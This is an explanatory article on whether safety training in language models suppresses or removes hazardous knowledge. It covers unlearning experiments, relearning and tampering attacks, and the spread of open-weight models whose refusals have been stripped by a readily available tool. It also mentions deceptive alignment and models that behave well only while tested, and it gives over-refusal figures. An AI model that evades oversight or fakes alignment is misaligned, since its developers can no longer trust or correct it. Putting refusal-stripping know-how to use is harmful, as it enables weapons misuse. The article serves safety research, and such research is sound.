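# Suppressing versus removing harmful capability in language models, and whether suppression is a real problem

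## What suppression and removal mean, and what the dispute is about

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Developers train these models on a vast amount of text from the internet, so the models pick up knowledge that could help someone do serious harm along with useful knowledge. Developers usually respond by training the model to decline dangerous requests, which changes its behavior but leaves most of what it has learned in place. AI safety researchers disagree about whether developers have any alternative, and about how dangerous it is for a model to keep knowledge it does not normally show.

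### From pretraining to refusal

A developer can train a language model that knows virology but declines dangerous questions about it. The first and longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the text of an enormous corpus. The corpus includes textbooks and research papers on viruses, so the model learns to explain how a virus enters a cell, and perhaps also how a laboratory might make one spread more easily. The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples. Refusal training is fine-tuning on examples in which a refusal follows a dangerous request. Afterwards, the model still answers a student who asks how vaccines work, but politely refuses someone who asks how to make a virus more contagious.

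Who can undo this depends on who has the weights. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Users reach a closed model only through its developer's servers, so the developer can add further safeguards, such as identity checks or a classifier. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that labels text, for example as harmful or harmless. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

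### Suppression, removal and gating

The virology model is an example of suppression, in which the capability stays in the weights but does not normally show in the model's behaviour. Removal means that the capability is absent from the weights, so regaining it takes about as much effort as learning it anew. Gating means that the developer keeps the capability but allows its use only under set conditions, through training, separate filters or checks on the user. For example, a vaccine researcher with a verified account might get an answer that an anonymous user does not.

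In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) drew much the same distinction for policymakers, between removing information from a model's weights and keeping it out of the model's outputs. Removal is hard because a model, unlike a database, has no record to find and delete. To be sure that a virology paper has no influence on a model, a developer has to train a new one on a corpus without that paper, and even this works only for discrete items of data. A model may learn how to synthesise a toxic molecule, one of their examples, from patterns across many documents, with no obvious one to remove.

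Developers who want removal anyway have two main methods. Pretraining data filtering removes text on a dangerous subject from the corpus before training begins. Unlearning trains a finished model to stop showing selected knowledge.

The second name is contested. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to keep it for a much stricter idea. Let D be the training data, F the part to forget, and Θ_R a model trained from scratch on D without F. A procedure that turns the original model into a new one, Θ′, counts as unlearning in their sense only if

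Dist(Θ′, Θ_R) ≤ τ,

where Dist is an agreed measure of the distance between the two (strictly, between the distributions of models that the two procedures produce, since training involves chance) and τ is a tolerance. Refusal training fails this test. So does a low score on WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cyber security, because a low score does not show that the model resembles one that never saw the data. A blanket refusal can even count against a method, since the retrained model would probably get some of the answers partly right.

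This definition is clear for deletion requests, but it is the wrong test for safety, because the retrained model may itself be dangerous. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model trained without any document containing a particular phone number can still produce that number from what it has learned about phone numbers. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) raises the same possibility for chemical synthesis, which a model might reconstruct by recombining harmless knowledge that it kept. Someone worried about weapons needs to know how hard it would be to get the capability back.

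### Removal as a matter of cost

Asking the model questions will not show whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports unlearning methods that brought accuracy on the forgotten material to zero while leaving the information fully restorable. A relearning test fine-tunes the model to see how easily the supposedly missing knowledge comes back. Roger describes a careful version in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about his work with Aghyad Deeb. It uses a set of independent facts that the model should have lost, fine-tunes the model on some of them, and tests it on the rest. Learning one fact gives no information about an unrelated one, so if accuracy rises on the held-out facts, they were still in the weights and the fine-tuning only got the model to answer.

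Tamper resistance is the amount of fine-tuning or other alteration of the weights that a safeguard withstands, and it varies widely. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More* (2025) reports that 16 steps of fine-tuning, each a single update of the weights, could undo leading unlearning methods. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data and found substantial resistance to as many as 10,000 steps.

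The number of training steps may be a poor measure of an attack's difficulty, though. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone equipped to run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be scarcer. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they are a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. An attacker would need people who could write, or at least recognise, the dangerous material itself. Nobody has established how much of it an attacker needs.

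Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured the loss differently, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models on text without medical content, then worked out how much compute an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well. If the filtered model used compute C_f and the ordinary one needs only C_b, the slowdown is C_f / C_b. It was about 7,000 for their largest models and most thorough filter. This ratio measures how far behind the filtered model is, but not how much compute an attacker would need to catch up, because an attacker would fine-tune on medical text alone and skip the rest of the web. Rathi and Radford ran a separate fine-tuning test to measure that.

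Calling a capability "removed" implicitly means that a given kind and amount of effort does not recover it. The term also applies only to the model's weights. A model that never learned a virology protocol may still be able to use one that a user pastes into the conversation or that a search tool retrieves.

### The inevitability argument

Some people think that a model able to refuse must also be a model able to harm. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

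1. To refuse a harmful request, a model must recognise that the request is harmful.
2. To recognise this, the model must know the harmful subject.
3. So a model that refuses reliably has the harmful knowledge in its weights.
4. So developers cannot remove the knowledge and keep the refusals. They can only gate its use.

Evidence could overturn premise 2. A shop assistant can decline to sell a restricted chemical without knowing the reaction that makes it dangerous. Similarly, the virology model might need only enough knowledge to recognize that a question is about making viruses more contagious, which is far less than it would need to answer the question. Rathi and Radford tested whether models work like this by teaching refusal to models that had learned almost no medicine.

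The answer may depend on what the developer wants to remove. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that something like premise 2 holds for propensities, which are tendencies such as toxicity or deception. They doubt that it holds for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training text. A participant in the discussion of *Deep forgetting and unlearning for safely scoped LLMs* wanted models that are not manipulative but can still notice when a human is manipulating them. It is hard to see how a developer could delete a model's knowledge of manipulation and keep its ability to recognize it.

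There is another gap between steps 2 and 3, because a separate classifier can do the recognising instead of the model that answers. Bogen and colleagues point out, in discussing copyright, that a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has probably had to learn what he looks like, so a developer might remove that knowledge from the model and still have it elsewhere in the system. For virology that could be a good trade, since a classifier that only outputs a label cannot write a protocol. A separate classifier does little for an open-weight model, whose users can choose not to run it.

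Rathi and Radford raise the worry that a model may need undesired knowledge in order to refuse properly, citing a blog post by Wu (2021), *Filtering vs finetuning*. Wu imagined a developer who deletes every racist document from the corpus, and a user who then asks for an essay defending a racist thesis. Wu argued that the output would depend on how well the model generalises from what it has read. The developer could instead keep the documents, use pretraining for "learning knowledge", and then fine-tune the model for "learning behavior", so that it argues against the thesis. Wu compared this to teaching a child about racism and how to combat it rather than sheltering the child from it, but called the analogy very imperfect.

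Wu also predicted that filtering would work less well as models improved, because a better model can infer the aim of a racist essay even if it has never seen one, and that fine-tuning would work better, because better models need fewer examples. Wu disclaimed strong opinions on what developers should do at the time, and did not claim that refusal is impossible without the knowledge. The four steps above are a stricter argument than Wu's, and they extend an idea about a propensity to facts about viruses. Someone could therefore accept everything in the post about racist essays and still reject premise 2 for virology.

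### The fragility argument

The opposing camp starts from the attacker:

1. Refusal training and other gates leave the capability in the weights.
2. Whatever is in the weights, some input or some alteration of the weights can bring out.
3. Attackers keep searching for the weakest point, and one success is enough.
4. So a gate fails sooner or later.

Rathi and Radford make roughly this argument, calling safeguards added after pretraining a perpetual "cat-and-mouse game". They say that removing a capability a model already has is extremely hard, and that even the classifiers around closed models fail against jailbreaks that are easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues are less critical of classifiers, which they say can significantly reduce the success rate of attacks but are unlikely to stop every one.

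Premise 3 is the one that evidence could overturn here, at least for closed models. A way through a gate may exist but take more time and skill than the people looking for it have, particularly if the developer is closing accounts and fixing weaknesses in the meantime. The conclusion is also vague about timing. A gate that lasts a week and one that lasts ten years both fail "sooner or later", and a developer deciding on a release needs to know which it has.

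Both arguments could be sound. If they are, someone will eventually break even the models that refuse well, and the only safe choice would be not to build or release certain models at all. If only the fragility argument is sound, developers should remove what harmful capability they can. If only the inevitability argument is sound, they have to rely on suppression, but it may be good enough.

### Who has to defeat the suppression

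How much force either argument has depends on who is trying to get at the capability, and with what access. Three situations need separating.

In **misuse of open weights**, the attacker can be anyone who downloads the model. They can fine-tune away its refusals, interfere with its internal workings as it runs, and leave out any filter the developer supplied. They can do this in private for as long as they like, and the developer cannot recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues call this freedom to modify the model the defining challenge of open-weight safety. Premise 3 of the fragility argument needs little defence here, and the main dispute is over how much of the capability the weights contain to begin with.

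**Misuse of a closed model.** The attacker is a user, who can normally only send text and read the replies. They have to get past the refusal training, and often past classifiers on inputs and outputs, while the developer can keep records and change the safeguards quickly. (A thief who copied the weights would be in the same position as someone who downloads an open model.) Removal is still of some interest to developers of closed models. Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, has experimented with filtering information about weapons of mass destruction out of pretraining data, reasoning that it is difficult to remove afterwards. Rathi and Radford suggest combining the approaches, with a filtered model for the general public and a fully capable one for trusted users. A successful jailbreak of the public model would then expose much less harmful capability. They add that the developer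 could make the fully capable model by training the missing material back in at reasonable expense.

**Misalignment** occurs when a model pursues ends or acts in ways that its developer and users did not intend. It requires no attacker or special access; the model need only be in use, perhaps with tools that let it act. The developer has usually suppressed a propensity, and the suppression fails when the model meets circumstances that its safety training did not cover. Testing is weak protection because it examines behaviour, and the model may behave well for as long as the test lasts. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Tung-Yu Wu (not the Wu who wrote the 2021 post) and colleagues (2026) judge that safety training and adversarial testing are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's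 aims.

It is unclear whether removal could help with misalignment. Rathi and Radford treat this as a separate line of research and expect their results on medicine to carry over. They suggest that developers might filter out stories about misbehaving AI, or information about how developers test and monitor their models. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities, which gives a reason for doubt. A filter can find the particular documents that contain facts about monitoring, but a tendency to deceive may not come from particular documents.

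## Unlearning experiments that hid knowledge instead of erasing it

The fragility argument begins with the claim that safety training leaves a capability in the weights. In 2023 this was hard to check on a full-size model, because researchers didn't know everything the model could do or what text it had been trained on. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, instead built small models with capabilities they had chosen, then fine-tuned the models and examined what had changed inside.

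### A wrapper around an old skill

In the main task, a small language model learned to count how often a, b or c occurred in strings from an artificial grammar. It was then fine-tuned to count only b. In some versions, the model had hardly ever practised counting b before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning strings always contained exactly one more b than a.

That gives the model two ways to get the right answer. It can learn to count b, or it can keep counting a and add one. If f(x) is the number of a's in a string x, this shortcut is g(f(x)), where g(n) = n + 1. Both methods give 5 for a string with 4 a's and 5 b's, but the shortcut also gives 5 for a string with 4 a's and 2 b's, where the correct answer is 2. The models with little training on counting b did well only on strings that fitted the pattern, which suggests that they were using the shortcut. Jain and colleagues call g a "wrapper",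 meaning a small transformation applied to the output of an existing capability.

The fine-tuned model kept its ability to count a's, even though its outputs suggested it had forgotten how. When the fine-tuning used a small learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), deleting between 5 and 15 neurons restored the skill. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity, could also still detect the number of a's partway through the network.

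The researchers then retrained the models on the original task. Models that had practised b properly recovered within 100 to 1,000 training steps. Models with the wrapper took about 3,000 steps, and a comparison model that had only ever learned to count b took 4,500. The difference between those last two is not very big, so the results of deleting neurons are better evidence for the wrapper than the relearning speed.

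In a second experiment, closer to ordinary language, Jain and colleagues trained models to write simple children's stories, some with plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. One fine-tuning recipe reduced twists to 12% of stories, the same share as in a control model that had never read a story with a twist. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 44% or 56% in the fine-tuned models, depending on the learning rate used to suppress twists, and 31% in the control. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up. The fine-tuned models relearned twists faster at first, but twists are easy to learn from scratch, so even true removal would not have lasted long here.

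### How RMU works

These models had gone through ordinary fine-tuning. A method designed to erase knowledge might do better. The best-known is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. RMU is still a common point of comparison. For example, *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) uses it as a main baseline.

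As a text passes through a language model, each layer turns it into a list of numbers called activations, which later layers use to predict the next word. RMU alters the weights so that hazardous text produces useless activations at one layer. It works as follows:

1. Collect a "forget" set of hazardous text, such as virology papers, and a "retain" set of ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles.
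2. Keep a frozen copy of the original model for comparison.
3. Pick a random direction u and a length c. The vector c·u is the target for hazardous text.
4. Run hazardous text through the model and measure how far its activations are from the target.
5. Run ordinary text through the model and the frozen copy, and measure how far apart their activations are.
6. Adjust the weights to shrink both distances, and repeat for a few hundred batches of text.

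Let M(x) be the activations of the model being changed and M₀(x) those of the frozen copy, both at the chosen layer. The quantities to minimise are

L_forget = average over hazardous text of ‖M(x) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over ordinary text of ‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖²

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

where α sets how strongly the method protects ordinary text.

Suppose a layer produced only two numbers. A virology sentence gives (3, 1), and the target is (6, 8). The forget loss is the squared distance between them, 3² + 7² = 58, and training pushes it towards zero. A sentence about cooking gives (2, 4). If an update moves that to (2, 5), the squared distance is 1, but α multiplies it. In Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, α was 1,200, so that shift would add 1,200 to the loss. Training therefore favours updates that change the layer's output for virology sentences but not for cooking sentences.

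This procedure does not locate where a fact is stored. An earlier version, CUT, tried to push the activations from those of an expert towards those of a novice. Its developers later found that the method worked because it made the activations larger, regardless of direction, so they replaced the novice direction with a random one. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* gives a theoretical account in which the scrambled activations lower the model's confidence in each next word, and the model produces wrong or nonsensical answers.

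Unlearning lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the multiple-choice biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But unlearning also hurt performance on a related topic, lowering the model's score on MMLU's ordinary virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give.

There was also some evidence that the knowledge had been erased. Linear probes did barely better than chance. An automated jailbreak that beat the original version of a larger model, Yi-34B, in under 50 steps got only gibberish from the RMU version after 2,500 steps, though the researchers tried it on just two prompts. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, promoted CUT on its web page *The WMDP Benchmark*, saying that unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge "altogether", unlike safeguards that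 teach a model to suppress it.

The researchers were more careful in the paper itself, noting that RMU changes only three layers and so "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". When they fine-tuned an RMU model on the hacking texts it was supposed to have forgotten, its cybersecurity score recovered. They replied that they had designed RMU for closed models, whose developer can apply it just before serving the model to users. The fine-tuning result was also ambiguous, because the texts might have taught the model the material again.

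### Separating hidden facts from newly taught ones

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed their relearning test to settle this ambiguity. They started from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If an unlearning method has truly removed the answer, the weights it leaves behind should look the same whichever year is correct. In symbols, θ is the original weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and Y the correct answer. Removal is complete when

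I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can directly measure whether unlearned facts remain in a large model, so the test approximates this by fine-tuning the model on some of those facts (T) and evaluating it on held-out ones (V) that are unrelated to T.

To see why the split matters, suppose 1,000 four-option questions are divided into 800 in T and 200 held out in V. The original model gets 160 of the 200 held-out questions right. After unlearning, it gets 50 right, which is what guessing would give, but the weights may still contain the facts.

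| | V before fine-tuning | T after fine-tuning | V after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts erased | 50 of 200 | 800 of 800 | 50 of 200 |
| Facts hidden | 50 of 200 | 800 of 800 | 150 of 200 |

Only the scores on V tell the two cases apart. Fine-tuning on T taught both models the answers to T, but T contains none of the answers to V.

This only works if the facts are independent. Suppose 60 of the held-out questions were rewordings of questions in T. A model with every fact erased would get those 60 right and guess about 35 of the other 140, for a total of 95. It would look as though nearly half the answers had survived. To avoid this, Deeb and Roger kept only 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions they started with. They also used dates of historical events and exam questions from unrelated subjects.

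They tested RMU and two other methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. One of the others trains the model to make the forgotten text less likely, and the other trains it on wrong answers. The measure of success was

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / accuracy on V of the original model after the same fine-tuning.

In the example above, if the fine-tuning leaves the original model's score at 160, the recovery rate is 150/160, or about 94%, for the hidden facts and 50/160, or about 31%, for the erased facts. For facts learned in pretraining, Deeb and Roger found recovery rates of at least 88% with every method. These figures are slightly inflated because a model could guess some answers correctly even after total erasure, but most of the knowledge had clearly survived. Weak unlearning doesn't explain the result, because the dates could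 still be recovered after RMU was applied so aggressively that the model's accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep dropped to 25%.

Deeb and Roger checked this test for both false positives and false negatives. They assigned random birthdays to invented people and applied the same fine-tuning on T to a model that had never seen those birthdays. It scored at most 31.2% on the birthdays outside T, so the fine-tuning was not leaking answers. They also built a model that definitely had hidden knowledge, by teaching birthdays to the first half of its layers and then applying unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays it was supposed to forget fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on T brought it back to 83%.

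One exception was birthdays that a model had learned through fine-tuning instead of pretraining. Recovery was still high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. An earlier draft reported that these facts came back too, but the result changed after a reviewer asked about duplicate names in the data and Deeb and Roger fixed them. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easier to remove. If so, a benchmark that tests unlearning on fictional facts the model has just been taught will overstate how thorough unlearning is.

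These experiments are now two years old, and later findings in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More* and *Suppression or Deletion* support the same conclusion. Filtering dangerous text out before pretraining has held up much better. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of thirteen unlearning methods, evaluations of methods that alter the weights still rest on the assumption that questions and answers are enough to show what knowledge is left.

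These results strongly support the first premise of the fragility argument, at least for facts and for the methods tested, but they support the conclusion less strongly. Deeb and Roger assumed an attacker who had the weights and 628 correct facts from the same subject. A user of a closed model could not run this attack unless the developer sold fine-tuning as a service. Deeb and Roger accept that removal is more than safety strictly requires, because making knowledge sufficiently hard to reach might be enough. They prefer removal because people tend to overestimate how well a model resists jailbreaks.

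A recovered test score is also weak evidence that a model could cause actual harm. *The WMDP Benchmark* points out that a model with a high score may still be unable to reason from its knowledge to the steps needed for a weapon. Deeb and Roger's test needs facts that cannot be guessed from one another, so they say that it does not cover skills such as programming. That is a serious gap for cyber security, where much of the danger comes from skill.

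### What refusal training changes inside a model

Most deployed models rely on refusal training, and researchers have also looked for its effects inside the network. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) again used an artificial language, with follow-up experiments on Llama models. Each input combined a task with a subject, because neither is dangerous alone. For example, "design a bike" and "give the history of bombs" are harmless, but "design a bomb" is not.

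"What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning? A Mechanistic Study" compared two ways of training a model to refuse with a form of unlearning. All three made small changes to the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one word's activations at a time. An MLP block multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and the changes tended to move unsafe inputs into the null space of W, the set of inputs for which Wx = 0. Almost nothing about those inputs got through that step, while safe inputs passed as before. The activations for safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters. Successful jailbreaks had activations close to those of safe requests, so the changes did not block them. This fits the wrapper idea well, because the training blocked requests the model classified as unsafe but left the underlying capability in place.

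*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training was similarly shallow in Llama 2 and Gemma models. It mostly changed the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a reply, where a refusal normally begins, and had much less effect on the rest. Once a harmful reply got past its opening, safety training therefore did little to stop it.

Developers can make suppression reach further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of safety examples in training and measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe reply. Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of recognising harm get stronger as a harmful reply goes on, even though the model keeps writing. So the shallowness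 seems to lie in how the model acts on harm rather than in how it recognises it. Better training can partly fix this, but the capability would still be suppressed rather than removed.

If safety training adds a distinct switch, that switch might occupy its own part of the network, which engineers could find and protect. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) looked for such a region in both weights and activations and found none that was linearly distinct. This complicates the idea that safety training only adds a separate layer around the model's capabilities, because a change can be small and easy to reverse without being cleanly separate from the rest of the model's behavior.

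How separate refusal is from general knowledge may depend on the model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) pushed activations in the direction associated with refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B with plain refusal training, a moderate push cut accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 35.5% to 16.5%, and a stronger one cut it to zero. In Gemma-2-9B, accuracy stayed between 53% and 55%.

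They mainly wanted to know whether the training method matters. They trained each of three untuned models of 8 or 9 billion weights in three ways: on example refusals, on refusals preceded by written reasoning about whether the request was harmful, and on pairs of better and worse replies. The table shows the results for two of the models on 420 harmful prompts, most of them disguised, and 250 harmless prompts that look suspicious.

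| Training | Llama: attacks that worked | Llama: harmless prompts refused | Gemma: attacks that worked | Gemma: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 6.0% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Example refusals | 34.3% | 59.6% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Refusals with reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Pairs of replies | 1.2% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |

The internal mechanism also varied with the training method. In Llama, after training on example refusals, a single attention head (a component that moves information between words) had the dominant influence on whether the model refused. Training on pairs of replies spread that influence across many MLP blocks. Training with reasoning produced a distinctive pattern in all three models. Refusal training therefore has no single mechanism or weakness, and older results about its fragility may not apply to models trained differently.

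The better figures should be treated with some caution. On a separate set of 2,000 adversarial prompts, training with reasoning reduced Llama's failure rate only from 55.5% to 45.3%. The pairs method also used differently selected training data, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method they tried spread refusals widely through the network with little loss of general ability while also allowing small edits to correct them.

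They also found that, in every case but one, activations at the first layer already influenced whether the model refused. They take this as a sign that the concept of harm comes from pretraining and that refusal training builds on it. This gives some support to the first step of the inevitability argument, that a model has to recognise harm to refuse. None of these experiments measured how much a model has to know about a subject to recognise harm in it.

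## Downloadable models with their refusals removed

Removing the refusals from an open-weight model used to take some knowledge of how models work internally. A free tool released in late 2025 automated the job, and people have since published thousands of altered models that no longer refuse.

The Financial Times tried the tool on Meta's Llama 3.3, which took less than ten minutes and required no specialist hardware. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, which republished the story, the altered model answered questions that the original had declined, such as one about the lethal dose of a poison. The test did not show that the answers were correct or would help anyone do harm.

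Removing a model's refusals was already cheap before the tool existed, and the tool mainly reduced the skill required. In *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, cites research from 2023 that cut the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion weights to about 1% for less than $200.

### How many stripped models there are

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. Both figures are self-reported. The download count is also a poor guide to the number of users, because one person or automated system can download a model many times.

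Other counts come from Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing models. A 2026 NPR story, WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, reported that the site listed over 6,000 models whose refusals had been removed with the most common technique, up from about 600 in 2024. Later in 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported more than 8,000 search results. Many of these listings are probably copies of one another.

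10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 repackaged versions on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Most of the latter were compressed to run on ordinary computers. People published about 89 originals a month before the tool came out and about 338 a month afterwards. A little over half of the originals published afterwards were made with the tool, which implies roughly 800 by early March. Weidmann gave his figure later and may have included repackaged versions, so the two figures could be consistent, but the estimate of 800 is better supported. It is still approximate, because 10a Labs used a language model to sort the listings and did not have people check the results.

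About 41% of the models with their refusals removed had between 3 and 8 billion weights, which is small enough to run on a good laptop. The easiest models to run therefore usually contain less knowledge than the largest ones.

### Measuring the safety gap

A stripped model is dangerous only if it will answer a harmful question and can answer it correctly. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combined the two in a single measure:

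effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly on a test of hazard-related knowledge, and compliance is the share of dangerous requests it agrees to answer. The safety gap is the effective dangerous capability of the model without refusals minus that of the original.

Ideally, researchers would ask a model realistic questions about weapons and have experts grade the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could be dangerous, so they measured accuracy and compliance separately. For accuracy they used WMDP, whose multiple-choice questions are mostly harmless in themselves. They recorded which option the model assigned the highest probability, so refusals could not lower the score. For compliance they wrote openly dangerous questions, including 283 about biological weapons, and had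 another language model judge whether each reply complied.

The table below uses invented numbers to show how the measure works. The first three rows show one model as it is trained to refuse and then has its refusals removed. The last row shows a different model that never learned the subject and guesses among four options.

| Invented example | Accuracy | Compliance | Effective dangerous capability |
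|---|---|---|---|
| Before refusal training | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| After refusal training | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| After someone strips the refusals | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Never learned the subject, refusals stripped | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.23 |

Refusal training cuts the final score from 0.72 to 0.04, but only by lowering compliance. Accuracy stays at 0.80, so restoring compliance returns the score to 0.72. The safety gap is 0.72 − 0.04 = 0.68. In the last row, a model that knows nothing about the subject still scores 0.23 by guessing, so small differences between low scores don't mean much.

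Dombrowski and colleagues tested five Llama models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology questions, but Llama 3.3, the model the Financial Times had chosen, complied much more often than the other four. Removing the refusals raised compliance to as much as 95% and hardly changed accuracy.

Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest. At 95% compliance, the highest rate in the study, those accuracies would give effective dangerous capabilities of about 0.52 and 0.81. The original models mostly stayed below 0.05 regardless of size, so the gap widened as the models grew. The same thing happened in Qwen 2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

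A developer who tests a model only with its safeguards in place could easily miss this, because a small model and a much more knowledgeable one would get similarly low scores. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed, though OpenAI ran a worst-case test before releasing its gpt-oss models. The problem is likely to grow as open models improve. They trailed the best closed models by less than a year, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

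Removing a model's refusals can damage the model, but doesn't always. Dombrowski and colleagues tried two removal methods and tested the resulting models on harmless trivia questions. One method typically lowered the quality of the answers by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. The other method made almost no difference.

Stripping a model also doesn't always remove every refusal. Hadley's organisation tested two stripped models on requests for help with terrorism, and they complied with 89% and 100%. A larger survey by Sokhansanj (2025), which 10a Labs cites, covered 8,608 uncensored models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. The original models also aren't always as strict as most of the Llama models. Hadley's test covered 27 models, 25 of which still had their safety training, and only 57% of all responses were full refusals. When the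 original model refuses less, the safety gap is smaller, but only because that model is already dangerous.

Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is a proxy. A model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than the harmless ones in WMDP, in which case the score is too high. They also studied only two families of models, both with ordinary refusal training. Safeguards designed to withstand fine-tuning might do better, although the researchers note that later work found these fairly brittle too.

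The measure also shows why removal appeals to people who worry about open models. Stripping out a model's refusals does not change its accuracy, but keeping a subject out of the training data lowers it. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, raised a version of the inevitability argument against this. He told the Financial Times that a model without the dangerous material might be "naive" and fail to detect malicious use. That concern is reasonable for a model that still has its refusals, but weaker once someone has stripped them, because recognising a malicious request does not make a model safer if it answers anyway.

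### What a developer gives up by releasing the weights

Closed models can fail too, but UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says their developers can detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses appear, control access, and withdraw the models. It says developers permanently lose these options once the weights are public.

A downloaded model can run without an internet connection, so its developer never sees the requests and has no accounts to ban. The developer can release a new version with stronger refusals, but anyone with the old version can keep using it, and they may be able to remove the refusals from the new one too.

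By contrast, CBS News reports that when Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts, then used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had been running an open model at home, its developer probably wouldn't have known.

Websites that host stripped models can do something to slow their spread. 10a Labs found that three accounts had produced 52% of the repackaged copies. One of these accounts, which produced 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models still circulate. Acting against the biggest distributors would make new stripped models harder to find and install, but wouldn't remove the copies people already have.

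Another obstacle for the largest models is that few people own the hardware to run them. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Hadley points out that the hardware obstacle is only logistical and disappears if someone runs a stripped version as an online service.

A California startup is already doing this with GLM-5.3, another large Chinese model. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the service still blocks text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. The host of a model can restore filters and account checks, but the host now decides how strict they are. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that the startup had not introduced robust identity checks. The startup's co-founder argues that defenders need to imitate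 attackers to keep up with them.

### The case for open release

On July 24, 2026, a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), urging the US government not to prohibit open weights. The letter had 77 signatories after three days, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and 235 by August 2, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), so the "more than 70 companies" often cited in news reports was accurate only for the first few days. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend even though most of their models are closed, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign.

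Much of the letter is about cost, competition and customers' control over their own technology. Its argument about safety has three main parts:

- **Transparency.** Outside researchers can examine an open model's behaviour and test it thoroughly, whereas a closed model may fail in ways that nobody outside the company can detect.
- **Defence.** Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. (Hugging Face used open models to investigate a break-in in July 2026, after the safeguards on closed models blocked the work.)
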